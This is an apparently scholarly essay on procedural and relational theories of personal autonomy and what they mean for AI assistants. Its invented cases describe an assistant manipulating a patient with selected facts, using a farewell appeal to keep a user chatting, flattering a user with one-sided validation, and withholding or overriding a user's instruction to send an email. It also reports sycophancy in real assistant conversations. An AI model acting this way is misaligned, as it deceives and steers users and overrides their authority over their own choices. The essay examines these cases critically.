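# Theories of personal autonomy and what each demands of AI assistants

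## What autonomy means and why assistants raise the question

Personal autonomy is self-government. A person has it when they govern their life by their own values and reasons, and not by someone else's will or by impulses they would disown. The word joins the Greek stems for "self" and "law", and it first applied to states. Feinberg (1983), in *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, gives 1623 as the earliest recorded English use, for a state's right to make its own laws, and suspects that "personal autonomy" is a political metaphor. English speakers extended the word to individuals only in the nineteenth century, as Darwall notes in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will* (2006). Autonomy is now a large part of why doctors need a patient's consent. It is also the usual ground for objecting to paternalism, the practice of interfering with or steering someone for their own good without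 their consent.

Philosophers disagree about what makes values and reasons a person's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides the proposed conditions into two groups. Competency conditions include the ability to think rationally and control oneself, as well as freedom from systematic self-deception. Authenticity conditions usually require that a person be able to reflect on their desires and accept them as their own.

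Engineers also use the word "autonomy" for machines that run without outside control, such as robot vacuum cleaners. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, call this functional autonomy. It has little to do with governing one's own life. When someone talks to an AI assistant, the autonomy at stake is the user's.

### Four uses of the word

Feinberg distinguished four meanings of autonomy as applied to individuals. It can refer to the capacity to govern oneself, the condition of actually doing so, an ideal of character, or the right to decide matters within one's own domain.

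Someone can be autonomous in one of these senses but not another. *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) gives the example of a hostage, who has the capacity for self-government but not the condition. An infant has neither, only the potential to develop the capacity. The ideal is more demanding than either, and perhaps nobody fully attains it, whereas any plausible notion of basic autonomy has to include most adults.

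Feinberg modelled the right to personal autonomy on national sovereignty. Peru alone has the right to govern its territory, and a person has a similar right over a personal domain, though its borders are much harder to draw. He thought the case was, if anything, stronger for persons than for states. Outsiders may sometimes enter a country to stop a massacre, because a state's parts are people with rights of their own. A person's parts are desires, purposes and organs, which have no rights of their own for outsiders to protect.

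The capacity is the basis of the other three, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* (1998). People have it in different degrees, but DeGrazia and Millum (2021), in *Autonomy*, hold that everyone competent enough to govern their own life has autonomy rights equally, including people who reason badly. An assistant could therefore harm either the capacity or the right without harming the other. If it cancelled a user's appointment against instructions, it would override the user's authority but leave their abilities untouched. If the same user let the assistant make every appointment for ten years, it would not override their authority, but they might become worse at deciding.

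Autonomy differs from liberty, which concerns whether a person can act without constraints and, on some views, has the means to get what they want. Autonomy concerns the desires and values that move them to act. A hypnotized person may be free to walk through any door, but want to walk through a particular one only because the hypnotist gave them that desire. Personal autonomy also differs from Kant's moral autonomy, the capacity to impose the moral law on oneself, because it extends to any part of life, moral or not.

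### One choice and a whole life

Local autonomy is autonomy over a single choice or area of life, while global autonomy is over a life as a whole. The usual example of the difference is the addicted smoker, who runs the rest of her life well but cannot control her smoking.

Rubel and colleagues give two contrasting cases. Ali mostly does as she pleases, but her employer keeps assigning her to projects she dislikes and ignores her requests for a change. She lacks local autonomy at work but still has global autonomy. Bari is poor and lives in an isolated community that expects her to care for relatives, cook for the family and obey her husband. She has wide latitude in how she does these things, so she has plenty of local autonomy, but she does not govern her life as a whole.

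Some philosophers, including Gerald Dworkin, would use "autonomy" only in the global sense. That would be awkward here, because conversation influences people one exchange at a time. As Rubel and colleagues point out, a manipulated choice can wrong someone without damaging their general ability to run their life. Conversely, a person could ask for advice a thousand times, have good reason to take it each time, and still end up with a life that somebody else has largely planned.

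### Whether the content of a choice matters

Suppose a woman thinks long and clearly about it and decides to live in obedience to her husband. Is that an autonomous choice?

A content-neutral account sets no limit on what an autonomous person may value or choose. Whether her decision is autonomous depends entirely on how she came to it and her attitude towards it. Substantive accounts restrict what she may value or choose, and on some versions a desire for one's own subjection can never count as autonomous, however carefully the person arrived at it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* reports that most current theories are content-neutral.

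Defenders of neutrality argue that people disagree about how to live, and that a notion of autonomy with values built into it counts only the lives the theorist approves of as autonomous. Critics reply that neutral accounts count too many lives as autonomous. Someone who has absorbed the belief that she matters less than others may reflect on her life and approve of it, yet still be living by other people's judgment of her. Lewis's *Getting Obligations Right* describes intermediate positions, "weaker" substantive accounts that leave a person's choices open but require her to have a certain attitude to herself, such as self-trust or self-respect.

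The dispute matters for a product that serves people of every creed. A substantive account of autonomy could give a developer reason to make the assistant question the wife's decision itself, while a content-neutral account could justify questioning only how she reached it.

### Respecting autonomy and promoting it

Respecting someone's autonomy means leaving their decisions to them, and promoting it means helping them become or remain able to decide well. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the first as duties to refrain from such things as coercion and manipulation, and the second as positive duties of support.

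Darwall illustrates the difference with parents who want their daughter to eat broccoli. They may give little weight to her protests when she is a small child. But when she comes back to stay in middle age, urging her to eat it over her protests is disrespectful, even if they are right that she would be better off, because they fail to recognise her authority. DeGrazia and Millum draw the same distinction in medicine, where autonomy is both one ingredient of a good life and a ground of rights. They quote Feinberg's remark that self-rule has to include "a right to err, to be mistaken, to decide foolishly".

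Promoting autonomy can conflict directly with respecting a person's claim to it. Darwall imagines a case in which your interfering with A would shock B into giving up a plan to interfere with C in exactly the same way. If autonomy were only a good to promote, you would have no reason to hold back, since one interference happens either way. But if A has a claim on you not to interfere, you must leave A alone regardless. Similarly, an assistant that tricked a user into dropping a domineering friend might give the user more control over their life, but it would do so by bypassing their judgment.

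An assistant can obey a user without supporting their autonomy, because users can give instructions that don't support their own ability to decide. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for whether assistants support human agency, notes a tension between following instructions and supporting the person who gives them.

Laitinen and Sahlgren think that software cannot literally respect anybody, because it is not a moral agent and has no duties. They argue that such systems still ought to be certain ways, and that designers, users and other responsible people have a duty to make them so. Talk of what an assistant "must" or "may" do is best read as shorthand for how these people ought to make it behave.

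### What is new about an assistant

An AI assistant is a program that people direct in ordinary language and that plans and carries out tasks for them, in line with what they expect. This is roughly the definition that *The Intercepted Self* (2025) adopts from Gabriel and colleagues. People have long taken advice from others, and secretaries have long acted for their employers, but AI assistants combine four traits that human advisers rarely have all at once.

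An assistant can make a fluent case for nearly any course of action and produce a new reply to each objection. It can also remember the user, so something said in March about a divorce may shape an answer about a job in September. The danger to autonomy is easy to miss because the user still makes the final choice. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), which examines how past interactions steer an assistant's later conduct, argues that having the final say over whether to use an assistant's output does not by itself establish control over the action the assistant carries out. It also matters whether the user can revise a direction they set earlier.

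An assistant responds to people's feelings. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) found people treating chatbots as confidants, friends, romantic partners and even spiritual companions. People also used them to think through ethical dilemmas and personal beliefs, which looks like an exercise of autonomy. But the study adds that the system constrains the conditions of that exploration even as it gives people a sense of self-direction. The assistant is also always available. A friend gets tired, has troubles of her own and eventually goes home, and each of these leaves a person to rely on their own judgment or someone else's.

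In *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the assistant Claude, examined a random sample of 1 million conversations with it. In roughly 6% of them, or about 60,000, people wanted a view on what to do next, such as whether to take a job or move halfway across the world. An automatic classifier found sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise, in 9% of these guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). These rates describe Claude's responses and don't show whether anyone chose differently because of them.

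Developers address these questions in alignment specifications, the documents they publish to say how their AI models should behave. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) treats such documents as explicit behavioural guidelines. Two of them matter most here. One is OpenAI's Model Spec, which was last revised on August 18, 2026, partly to clarify how models should relate to teenagers, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The other is Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, in which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out the company's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour and describe the text as crucial to training.

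A model's behaviour can fall short of its specification. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) states that the Spec usually runs zero to three months ahead of what the models do. The Spec also covers the model but not the whole product. Memory, one of the four traits above, is a product feature, so it lies partly outside the Spec.

### Four test behaviours

The disagreements about autonomy are easier to see in particular cases. The four that follow are invented.

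In *selective persuasion*, the assistant uses selected true facts and its knowledge of the user to change a decision about treatment. Marta tells it that she has decided against chemotherapy after her operation. It answers that the drugs cut the risk of the cancer returning by a third and that many patients keep working throughout. "You told me you want to dance at Inês's wedding," it adds. Marta books the treatment without learning that in her case the risk would fall only from six in a hundred to four, or that the drugs can numb the fingers, which she would have wanted to know because she is a cellist.

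The *farewell appeal* is a much smaller case, in which the assistant tells a user who is logging off that it will miss them. Tom types that it is late and he is going to bed, and the assistant replies, "Already? I'll miss you." Nothing stops him from closing the window, but he stays another twenty minutes.

In *one-sided validation*, the assistant takes the user's side in a quarrel. Leila describes a row with her sister over who should look after their father, and asks whether she was unreasonable. "Not at all," the assistant replies. "You've carried this alone for years, and she was being selfish." It has heard only Leila's account and does not ask what her sister said.

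The *personal verdict* is an answer to a direct question. A woman writes several long messages about her marriage and ends with "Should I leave him?" The assistant answers "Yes." She wanted an opinion, unlike Marta, who had not asked anyone to change her mind. Even so, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how real conversations with language models may disempower people, lists confident moral judgments as a warning sign when they replace helping users clarify their own values.

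Whether any of this wrongs the user depends on what autonomy is. Doctors face the same difficulty. Lewis examined shared decision making, in which doctor and patient pool information and preferences before choosing a treatment, and found that different conceptions of autonomy give the doctor different obligations. If autonomy is a legal authority over one's own body, the doctor respects it by accepting a capable patient's refusal. If it is a capacity that relationships can strengthen or weaken, the doctor also has to attend to the relationships that shaped the refusal.

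The main accounts form three families. On a procedural account, a choice is autonomous if the person formed it and endorses it in the right way, whatever its content. On a relational account, autonomy depends on a person's social relations, which either cause it or are part of what it is. On a capacity-based account, autonomy requires having and using certain abilities, such as understanding and reasoning, to a sufficient degree. These families overlap, since most procedural accounts also require some competence, and relational accounts can be content-neutral or substantive.

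## Procedural accounts: a choice is one's own if one endorses it

Most procedural accounts of autonomy descend from *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), by the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Frankfurt argued that people differ from other creatures that have desires because people also have desires about their desires.

A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or to be rid of, a first-order desire. Frankfurt uses "will" for the desire that actually moves a person to act, and "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be one's will. He separates volitions from other second-order desires because people can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. He imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving in order to understand them, but does not want to take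 the drug.

Frankfurt then compares three addicts, all of whom will certainly take the drug. The unwilling addict craves the drug but also wants to abstain, and he wants the second desire to win. When he gives in, the craving is literally his, yet he can truthfully say that he acted against his will. The wanton addict may feel the same two desires, and may be ingenious in getting the drug, but he doesn't care which desire prevails. The willing addict is delighted to be addicted and would try to revive the craving if it faded. He would take the drug whatever he thought of his craving, so Frankfurt denies that his will is free, but holds that he takes the drug freely because the craving is the desire he wants to act on.

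Philosophers adopted this structure as a theory of autonomy, on which people govern themselves when they act on desires they endorse. Endorsing a desire can take little thought, as when a kind person is glad to be kind without ever having considered the matter. In his lectures *Taking Ourselves Seriously* (2005), Frankfurt adds that people can accept a desire "in weary resignation". His theory excludes desires that a person disowns. If a loving father feels a sudden impulse to kill his son, on Frankfurt's view the impulse gives him no reason to act, not even a weak one.

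Gerald Dworkin developed a similar theory in the 1970s and added a condition on how the endorsement comes about. Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, held that a person must identify with the influences that motivate her, and that this identification must meet certain procedural constraints. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, quotes him as requiring that nothing make the process of identification "in some way alien to the individual". He called this procedural independence. If a hypnotist gives a woman both a craving for work and her approval of it, she lacks procedural independence. A woman who enlists in the army after thinking it over is procedurally independent, although she will spend years under orders. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) reserves the word "procedural" for theories like Dworkin's and calls Frankfurt's "structural". Neither theory limits what an autonomous person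 may choose, however, so both are procedural in the wider sense.

Dworkin's condition takes the notion of "alien" for granted, but a theory of which desires are a person's own has to explain it. Vice argues that someone can meet both of Dworkin's conditions and still not be autonomous. Much of the later work tries to identify which influences are alienating.

### The case for endorsement

Suppose a surgeon gives up her career to join a silent religious order, and her colleagues think it a terrible waste. On a procedural account, whether her choice is autonomous depends on whether it expresses what she cares about, not on what her colleagues think of it.

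This is the main attraction of such accounts. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frankfurt and Dworkin wanted to know which decisions deserve protection from paternalism, and they settled on those rooted in a person's own values and commitments. A man who keeps gambling while wishing he could stop has a weaker claim to be left alone than the surgeon has, and we can see this without judging that prayer is better than gambling. A drawback is that a contented gambler has as strong a claim as the surgeon.

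Procedural theorists value this neutrality, and they accuse many relational accounts of perfectionism, which means imposing one ideal of living well. Neutrality also has a practical appeal for developers of AI assistants. Their users include nuns, soldiers and traders, and a developer who uses endorsement as the test of autonomy doesn't have to rank these ways of life.

### What makes the higher desire one's own

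Gary Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asked why a second-order desire should have any special authority, since it is only another desire. The unwilling addict's wish not to act on his craving is one more desire competing with the others. He might be as indifferent to his second-order desires as the wanton is to his cravings. And if a second-order desire needs a third-order desire to give it authority, the third needs a fourth, and so on without end.

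Frankfurt had foreseen the regress in 1971. He wrote that when someone commits decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask. Watson called this arbitrary. The philosopher Adrian Piper objected that people can't just decide whether a question remains open, because a discerning observer will still see questions in an unresolved matter. If someone stops examining her desires because she lacks the stamina to continue, that doesn't give authority to the last desire she reached.

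In a later essay, *Identification and Wholeheartedness*, Frankfurt answered that a commitment is decisive when a person makes it without reservation and sees no reason to keep deliberating. He compared this to checking a sum repeatedly, an example that MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes also discuss. A person might stop checking because she is tired, but if she stops because she is sure of the answer, her decision to stop is not arbitrary. She could still be wrong, as could anyone who reaches a conclusion.

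This answers the charge of arbitrariness. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, agrees that Frankfurt's replies stop the regress, but thinks they fail to provide what Frankfurt wanted, an adequate basis for being a person. Watson's question about authority also remains unanswered, since a woman may be at peace with her desire because somebody else removed her doubts. Wholeheartedness is also a demanding requirement. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Edwina Barvosa-Carter objects that ambivalence is inescapable for many people who inherit conflicting traditions. The daughter of immigrants may feel torn all her life between her parents' customs and her friends', and still run her life well.

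Watson himself proposed looking at what people value instead of what they want to want. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face without seeing anything good in doing so. A person's values are, roughly, the aims and principles they would state when calm and not deceiving themselves. Being calm matters because, as Watson noticed, a strong desire can make someone sincerely think a thing is worth doing, but only while the desire lasts.

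### Implanted values

If endorsement is all that makes a choice one's own, somebody else could supply it. *Moral Responsibility* (Mele, 2025) describes an exceptionally kind woman who has worked hard to become so. Manipulators give her the values of a ruthless killer overnight, without her consent, and she acts on them the next morning. *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame* (Talbert, 2009) recounts an older version, in which a woman named Beth becomes a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. Beth doesn't have to feel any inner conflict about her new desires, so by Frankfurt's standard they are as much her own as Manson's are his.

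Frankfurt accepted this. In his view, people take responsibility for their character by identifying with it now, however they came to have it. He reasoned that nobody designs their own life from scratch, so if outside causes were enough to disqualify Beth's values, they would disqualify everyone else's too.

Talbert also defends the conclusion that Beth is responsible. If she maliciously injures someone, she shows real ill will, and her victim can reasonably resent it without asking where it came from. But this argument is about blame, since the victim's resentment depends on what Beth's act expresses towards him. Her autonomy depends on whether she is running her own life, and before the manipulation she had spent years becoming someone who would never do this. We can consistently blame the new Beth and think that the manipulators took away her control over her life.

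Frankfurt wrote that if someone deliberately turns another person into a willing addict, both may be fully responsible for the drug-taking, just as two people who flick separate switches at the same moment are each fully responsible for the light going on. A developer could therefore be responsible for what a manipulated user does. But if autonomy requires only endorsement, a user who endorses the resulting choice has not lost any autonomy.

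Mele's remedy is a narrow historical condition. People do not act freely, and are not responsible for what they do, if three things are true together. Manipulators suddenly and radically changed their values without their consent. Their former values, for which they were responsible, ruled out even the desire to act this way. And they now either can't do otherwise or can do so only in a way that depends on the new values. Mele requires only that a person lack such a history, not that they have any particular past, because he can't rule out that Athena, an imaginary being who comes into existence as an adult, is responsible for her first act. Conversation rarely changes anyone so fast or so thoroughly, so his condition applies to almost nothing an assistant does. That doesn't clear the assistant, though, because Mele leaves open that people can lose responsibility in other ways.

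### How the desire arose

John Christman's test applies to more ordinary influence. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, he argues that a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she would not feel deeply alienated from it after reflecting on how she came to have it. To be alienated from a desire is to want to reject it and to feel it as an outside constraint. He imagines a revolutionary who is still devoted to the cause only because kidnappers once tortured her, though she has suppressed the memory. If discovering this would lead her to disown her convictions, she does not hold them autonomously.

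Christman considers a person's attitude to a desire, given its history, rather than their attitude to the history itself. A man may think his parents were too strict and still accept the person he became. Christman also does not require wholeheartedness, because someone can view a desire with irony or mixed feelings without wanting to be rid of it. He lets people reflect on one trait at a time, so nobody has to inspect their whole self from the outside.

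A thorough manipulator could still defeat the basic test. If someone told Beth about her transformation, she might laugh and keep her new values, since she would be judging the change by those values. Christman therefore adds that the reflection must not take place under influences that prevent normal self-awareness, such as drugs, intimidation or an education that gave someone very little chance to raise questions. The test depends heavily on this condition, but listing the influences doesn't explain why they belong on the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) raises this objection to any theory that merely stipulates which influences corrupt a person's reasoning.

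### Whether procedure is enough

One explanation is that the corrupting influences cut people off from reasons. In *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy*, Knutzen (2020) treats the ability to discern and act on what genuinely matters as the core of autonomy, and authenticity as secondary. On this view, someone who calmly endorses all her desires but can't take in anything that counts against them has too little control of her life to be autonomous.

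Endorsing a choice does not seem to be enough to make it one's own. Suppose a man signs a petition in favour of a new road, thinking that it opposes the road. He endorses signing and feels no conflict about it, but he has not authorised himself to support the road. *Autonomy, Self-appraisal, and the Motive of Care* argues that adding a requirement of rational reflection does not solve the problem, because requiring only a little leaves fatal counterexamples and requiring a lot excludes people who plainly are autonomous. It concludes that no procedure of rational reflection confers autonomy.

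How much a procedural theorist must concede depends on what counts as a reason. The man with the petition lacked a fact that bore on his own aims. Christman's account already covers such cases, because it requires rationality and access to minimally accurate information. But if reasons include truths about what is worth wanting, the surgeon in her silent order may lack autonomy because she is wrong about God. Knutzen argues that views of his kind need not conflict with liberal commitments. Still, if an assistant were built on such a view, somebody would have to decide which values are genuine, and in practice that would be its developer. The objection shows that endorsement alone is not enough for autonomy, but the missing facts can be ones that matter by the person's own standards.

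### Actual, predicted and idealised endorsement

It also matters whether the endorsement is actual, predicted or idealised. Actual endorsement is the approval a person gives. Predicted endorsement is the approval someone expects her to give. Idealised endorsement is the approval she would give if she had all the relevant information and were thinking clearly. In a footnote to his lectures, Frankfurt says his theory could easily accommodate idealised endorsement by considering what people would care about if they were properly acquainted with it. He regards this as a plain question of fact, and perhaps it is, but we have no direct way to check the answer.

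Suppose Ruth, a nurse, has spent a week considering a job two hundred miles away and now tells her assistant to email her acceptance. The assistant has a record of a year of their conversations, during which she twice turned down similar moves and was later glad to have stayed near her mother. It has also come across the hospital's published board papers, which include a plan to close the ward she would join. Ruth hasn't heard about the plan.

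An assistant that acts on actual endorsement sends Ruth's email, perhaps after asking whether she is sure. One that acts on predicted endorsement might estimate that by spring she would wish she had stayed, and so hold the email back or keep mentioning her mother until she changed her mind. Ruth might well be grateful afterwards, but the pressure would have helped produce the gratitude that was supposed to justify it.

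An assistant guided by idealised endorsement could do one of two things. It could conclude that a fully informed Ruth would refuse the job, and refuse it in her name. Or it could tell her about the ward and wait for an answer. If she replies that even a year there would be worth it, the assistant sends the email, and her actual endorsement is now better informed.

Of the three, only actual endorsement is something Ruth does. A prediction of what she would approve is useful when nobody can ask her, and an estimate of what she would want with full information is a good guide to what to tell her. Neither gives an assistant grounds to overrule her answer, because that would replace her judgment with a model of it, even if the model were accurate. Christman's test is also hypothetical, but he changes far less about her situation. He asks how she would respond if she knew where the desire came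 from and could reflect normally.

### Verdicts on the four behaviours

If endorsement is all that autonomy requires, the *selective persuasion* doesn't undermine Marta's autonomy. When she books her chemotherapy, she wants it and is content to want it, and she is thinking about Inês's wedding. The assistant's choice of figures is part of how she came to want it, but Frankfurt holds that how a desire arose doesn't matter.

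Christman's condition probably reverses the verdict. If Marta learned that the assistant had picked the more impressive figure, left out the risk to a cellist's fingers and brought up the wedding in order to move her, she might want to be rid of her desire for the treatment. In that case, the desire was never autonomous. But she might instead be furious with the assistant and keep the appointment, because even the small real benefit matters to her. Her choice would then meet the condition. The assistant behaved identically in both cases and couldn't have known how she would react, so a developer needs a rule that doesn't depend on her reaction. A sensible rule would forbid any method of persuasion that works only as long as the user doesn't know about it.

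Strangely, bare endorsement can be stricter about the *farewell appeal*, where far less is at stake. Tom had decided to go to bed. If he lingers for twenty minutes while wishing he weren't so easily persuaded to stay, he is a very mild version of the unwilling addict. If he has no view of the desire that keeps him there, he is closer to the wanton. If he enjoys staying, Frankfurt would have no objection. Christman would ask how Tom would feel about his wish to stay once he knew where the assistant's line came from. If Tom learned that the developer had trained the assistant to produce such lines after finding that they lengthen conversations, he might well disown the wish. If he had set up the companion to complain when he leaves, he would already know where the line came from.

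Leila's case is harder. When she asked whether she had been unreasonable to her sister, she was engaged in the kind of reflection central to procedural accounts, and the *one-sided validation* ended it. She now has fewer reservations about her anger, so she is better off by the standard of wholeheartedness, which is a strong reason to doubt that standard. The historical condition handles her case better. Leila knows that the assistant heard only her side, but she may not know that it would have told her sister much the same thing. If learning this would make her disown her certainty, the certainty is not her own. The validation also came close to breaking Christman's further rule, because it acted on the reflection itself.

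The *personal verdict* passes a test of endorsement alone if the woman comes to accept "Yes" as her own answer. It usually passes the historical test as well, because she asked for an opinion, knows who gave it, and knows it rests on a few long messages she wrote. The exception is a woman who leaves her husband because of that one word and later can't find any reason of her own for leaving. She might feel alienated from the decision even though nobody hid anything from her. An assistant could guard against this by giving reasons with its answer, which she could then accept or reject.

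### What the account requires and permits

Christman's condition gives developers a reason to disclose an assistant's aims. Users can't reflect on how a desire arose if they don't know that the assistant was trying to produce it, or which of their past remarks it used. If Marta saw only a general notice that the product "may personalise responses", she would not know why the wedding came up.

Watson observes that strong desires colour judgment while they last, so an assistant should give users time to reflect. If it has just made a moving case for chemotherapy, it shouldn't offer to book it in the same message. Reversibility also matters, because people often reflect after they act. Christman holds that autonomous people must be able to alter the traits they repudiate, and by extension an assistant should prefer steps that a user can undo. Chemotherapy is hard to undo, so time to reflect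 beforehand matters more.

More reflection isn't always better. Christman gives the example of someone who comes in to breakfast and announces that she has been reconsidering the value of her relationship. Even if she has decided that she is more committed than ever, her partner may be shaken. Christman thinks the same can happen within one mind, where examining a commitment can weaken it. Users need the chance to reflect without being constantly prompted to. An assistant that tried to support their autonomy by asking every week whether they still endorsed their marriages would do harm.

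Within these limits, an assistant may do much that would be questionable on other accounts. It may help the surgeon write to her abbess, or help a wife plan a life of obedience to her husband. It may make every appointment for a user who knows that her own planning skills will weaken and doesn't mind, although on a capacity-based account the lost skill would count against the arrangement. It may even use emotional pressure at a user's request. The unhappy gambler could tell his assistant to bring up his daughter whenever he asks about betting odds. He chooses the method and knows its purpose, and it strengthens the desire he wants to act on.

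### When the assistant shapes the reflection

All of this assumes that users can step back from an influence and judge it, but people also use assistants to help them do that. If Marta has doubts the next morning, she may put them to the same assistant, and it can defend its own conduct as fluently as it argued for the chemotherapy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that manipulation can taint a person's reflective judgments about their desires as much as the desires themselves.

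The influence can be as slight as a choice of words. Charles Taylor (1976), in *Responsibility for Self*, describes someone who struggles with overeating and sees it as a matter of dignity and degradation, until another person persuades him that it is only a question of cholesterol and missed pleasures. Taylor calls this a conflict of self-interpretations, and thinks the interpretation someone adopts partly shapes what their experience means to them. Assistants often offer such interpretations. If an assistant tells Leila that her guilt about her sister is "people-pleasing", she may reflect honestly and reject the guilt, but she will be reflecting on the assistant's description of it. Christman finds a similar error in Thomas Hardy's novel *Jude the Obscure*, where Jude reflects on his love for his cousin Sue and, without anyone else's influence, misdescribes it as friendly concern.

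Christman's rule against distorted reflection covers only factors that guarantee a particular result. Assistants seldom guarantee a conclusion but make one somewhat more likely across many conversations, and the rule would permit nearly all of this influence. A procedural account for assistants needs a stricter rule, perhaps one that gives little weight to users' approval when the assistant has steered the reflection behind it.

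That would rule out the evidence of endorsement that is easiest to collect, the rating a user gives at the end of a conversation. *Who's in Charge?* found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. Better evidence would come from asking users again a week later, after telling them how the assistant had tried to influence them and giving them a chance to talk it over with someone else. Marta might talk to her oncologist, or to another cellist who has had the drugs.

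## Relational accounts: autonomy depends on how one stands to others

On a procedural account, talking to the other cellist helps Marta check whether she really endorses the treatment. Relational theorists think other people matter more than this, because a person's autonomy depends on how she stands to others, for instance on who listens when she objects and who has power over her.

Relational accounts grew out of an objection that feminist philosophers raised in the 1980s and early 1990s. They objected that the autonomous person described in textbooks was a "self-made man" who needs nobody and doesn't let feelings disturb his reasoning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, they doubted that such self-sufficiency was worth wanting. Khader, in *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, adds that this man has time to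 think because somebody else cooks his meals.

Some feminists wanted to give up the concept of autonomy. Sarah Hoagland called it "thoroughly noxious" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy) because it encourages people to see their ties to others as limits. Others thought women would lose too much without it, because a woman who can't claim autonomy has a weaker defence against people who want to decide for her. Mackenzie and Stoljar's 2000 collection *Relational Autonomy* gathered essays by philosophers who wanted to keep the concept and rebuild it around people's social lives. Its title is now the usual name for such accounts.

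The complaint about self-sufficiency doesn't refute the procedural theories. Someone can endorse a life spent caring for others as wholeheartedly as a life alone, and Frankfurt and Christman would count both as autonomous. To disagree with them, a relational theorist has to make a stronger claim about other people.

### Causes and ingredients

Almost everyone accepts that people become autonomous with other people's help. Children learn to weigh reasons by arguing with parents and teachers, and someone whose family mocks every opinion she offers may stop forming opinions. This is a causal claim, and a procedural theorist can accept it. *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy* (Baumann, 2008) describes a stronger, constitutive claim, that a person's autonomy consists at least partly in her social environment or standing. On this view, social relations are part of autonomy in the way an opponent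 is part of a chess game, and do more than help produce it, as a coach might help produce good play.

Khader's *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (2020) recounts two cases from the philosopher Marina Oshana that show how the two claims differ. Two women come to endorse being submissive housewives through the same psychological process, but only one of them lives in a society that would let her leave. If relations are only causes of autonomy, the women are equally autonomous, because the causes have had the same effect on both. If relations are ingredients of autonomy, the woman who could leave is more autonomous, even though her psychology is no different from the other woman's.

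A developer who accepted only the causal claim would want to know how an assistant affects users' confidence and judgment over time. One who accepted the constitutive claim would also have to examine the terms on which users depend on the assistant, since those terms could reduce users' autonomy even if no test showed a change in their judgment.

### Power over one's own life

In *Personal Autonomy and Society*, Oshana (1998) argues that theories like Frankfurt's make autonomy depend only on a person's psychology. She imagines a man who chooses to become a slave, after careful thought and without pressure, and is content with his life. Oshana denies that he is autonomous, because his master now decides how he lives. Even if a lenient master let him do as he liked for years, he would still need the master's permission.

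For Oshana, autonomy is actual power and authority over the matters that shape one's life. It describes a person's life as a whole rather than single choices, so a slave can lack autonomy and still choose his supper autonomously. A person's preferences don't determine whether they are autonomous. Oshana counts a newly released prisoner as autonomous, provided he is mentally competent, even if he would rather go back to prison.

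Oshana takes the same view of Thomas Hill's example of the Deferential Wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and moves to a new city for his job. She rarely forms interests of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. She seems to have no doubts about any of this, so she passes Frankfurt's test. Oshana holds that she lacks autonomy "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient".

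One could reply that Oshana is describing liberty, and that the slave is autonomous but unfree. Oshana answers that controlling one's motives is not enough to control one's life. This dispute is partly about what the word "autonomy" means. But autonomy is supposed to be self-government, and it is hard to see how someone governs his life if another person can overrule all his decisions.

Joseph Raz reached a similar view without starting from the oppression of women. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he held that an autonomous person needs the right mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from others. He imagines a woman alone on a desert island, hunted by a wild animal. She may be brilliant at staying alive, but the need to escape determines nearly everything she does. She has independence, since nobody dominates her, but she lacks adequate options. Raz defines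 independence as freedom from coercion and manipulation, so a person with many good options still loses it if someone manipulates her choice among them.

### Speaking for oneself

Andrea Westlund gives a different diagnosis of the Deferential Wife. In her view, autonomous people are disposed to answer for their commitments when others challenge them. If a friend asks the wife why she gave up her old life to move, she will give her husband's reasons. If the friend then asks whether those are good reasons for *her*, she may have nothing to add.

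A person can answer criticism without winning the argument. Westlund compares two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate place. She counts as autonomous the one who is prepared to take up other people's criticisms, though they never convince her, but not the one who won't engage with criticism at all. In a reply to her critics, Westlund describes the autonomous person as "one reflective, responsible self among many". Her condition is relational because it refers to other people, but it demands very little of the company someone actually keeps. A hermit could satisfy it by being ready to answer criticism, even if no one ever offered any.

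Paul Benson adds that autonomy requires people to regard themselves as fit to answer for what they do. He describes an excitable, imaginative woman whose husband, a doctor she trusts, treats her outbursts as signs of mental instability. She comes to believe him and, though she can reason as well as ever, no longer thinks herself fit to answer for her actions. In a symposium on Westlund's work by Benson, Christman and colleagues (2011), he argues that people need this self-regard first, because they won't hold themselves answerable unless they think they are competent and worthy to answer. He calls the view weakly substantive.

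Another of Benson's characters poses a problem for both conditions. She is a college student with good marks and many friends who feels bad about herself because she lacks "the right look". She spends a great deal of time and money on her hair and body. She might defend all this fluently and consider herself perfectly fit to do so. Natalie Stoljar argues in *Answerability* (2018) that readiness to answer may be enough for moral responsibility but not for autonomy.

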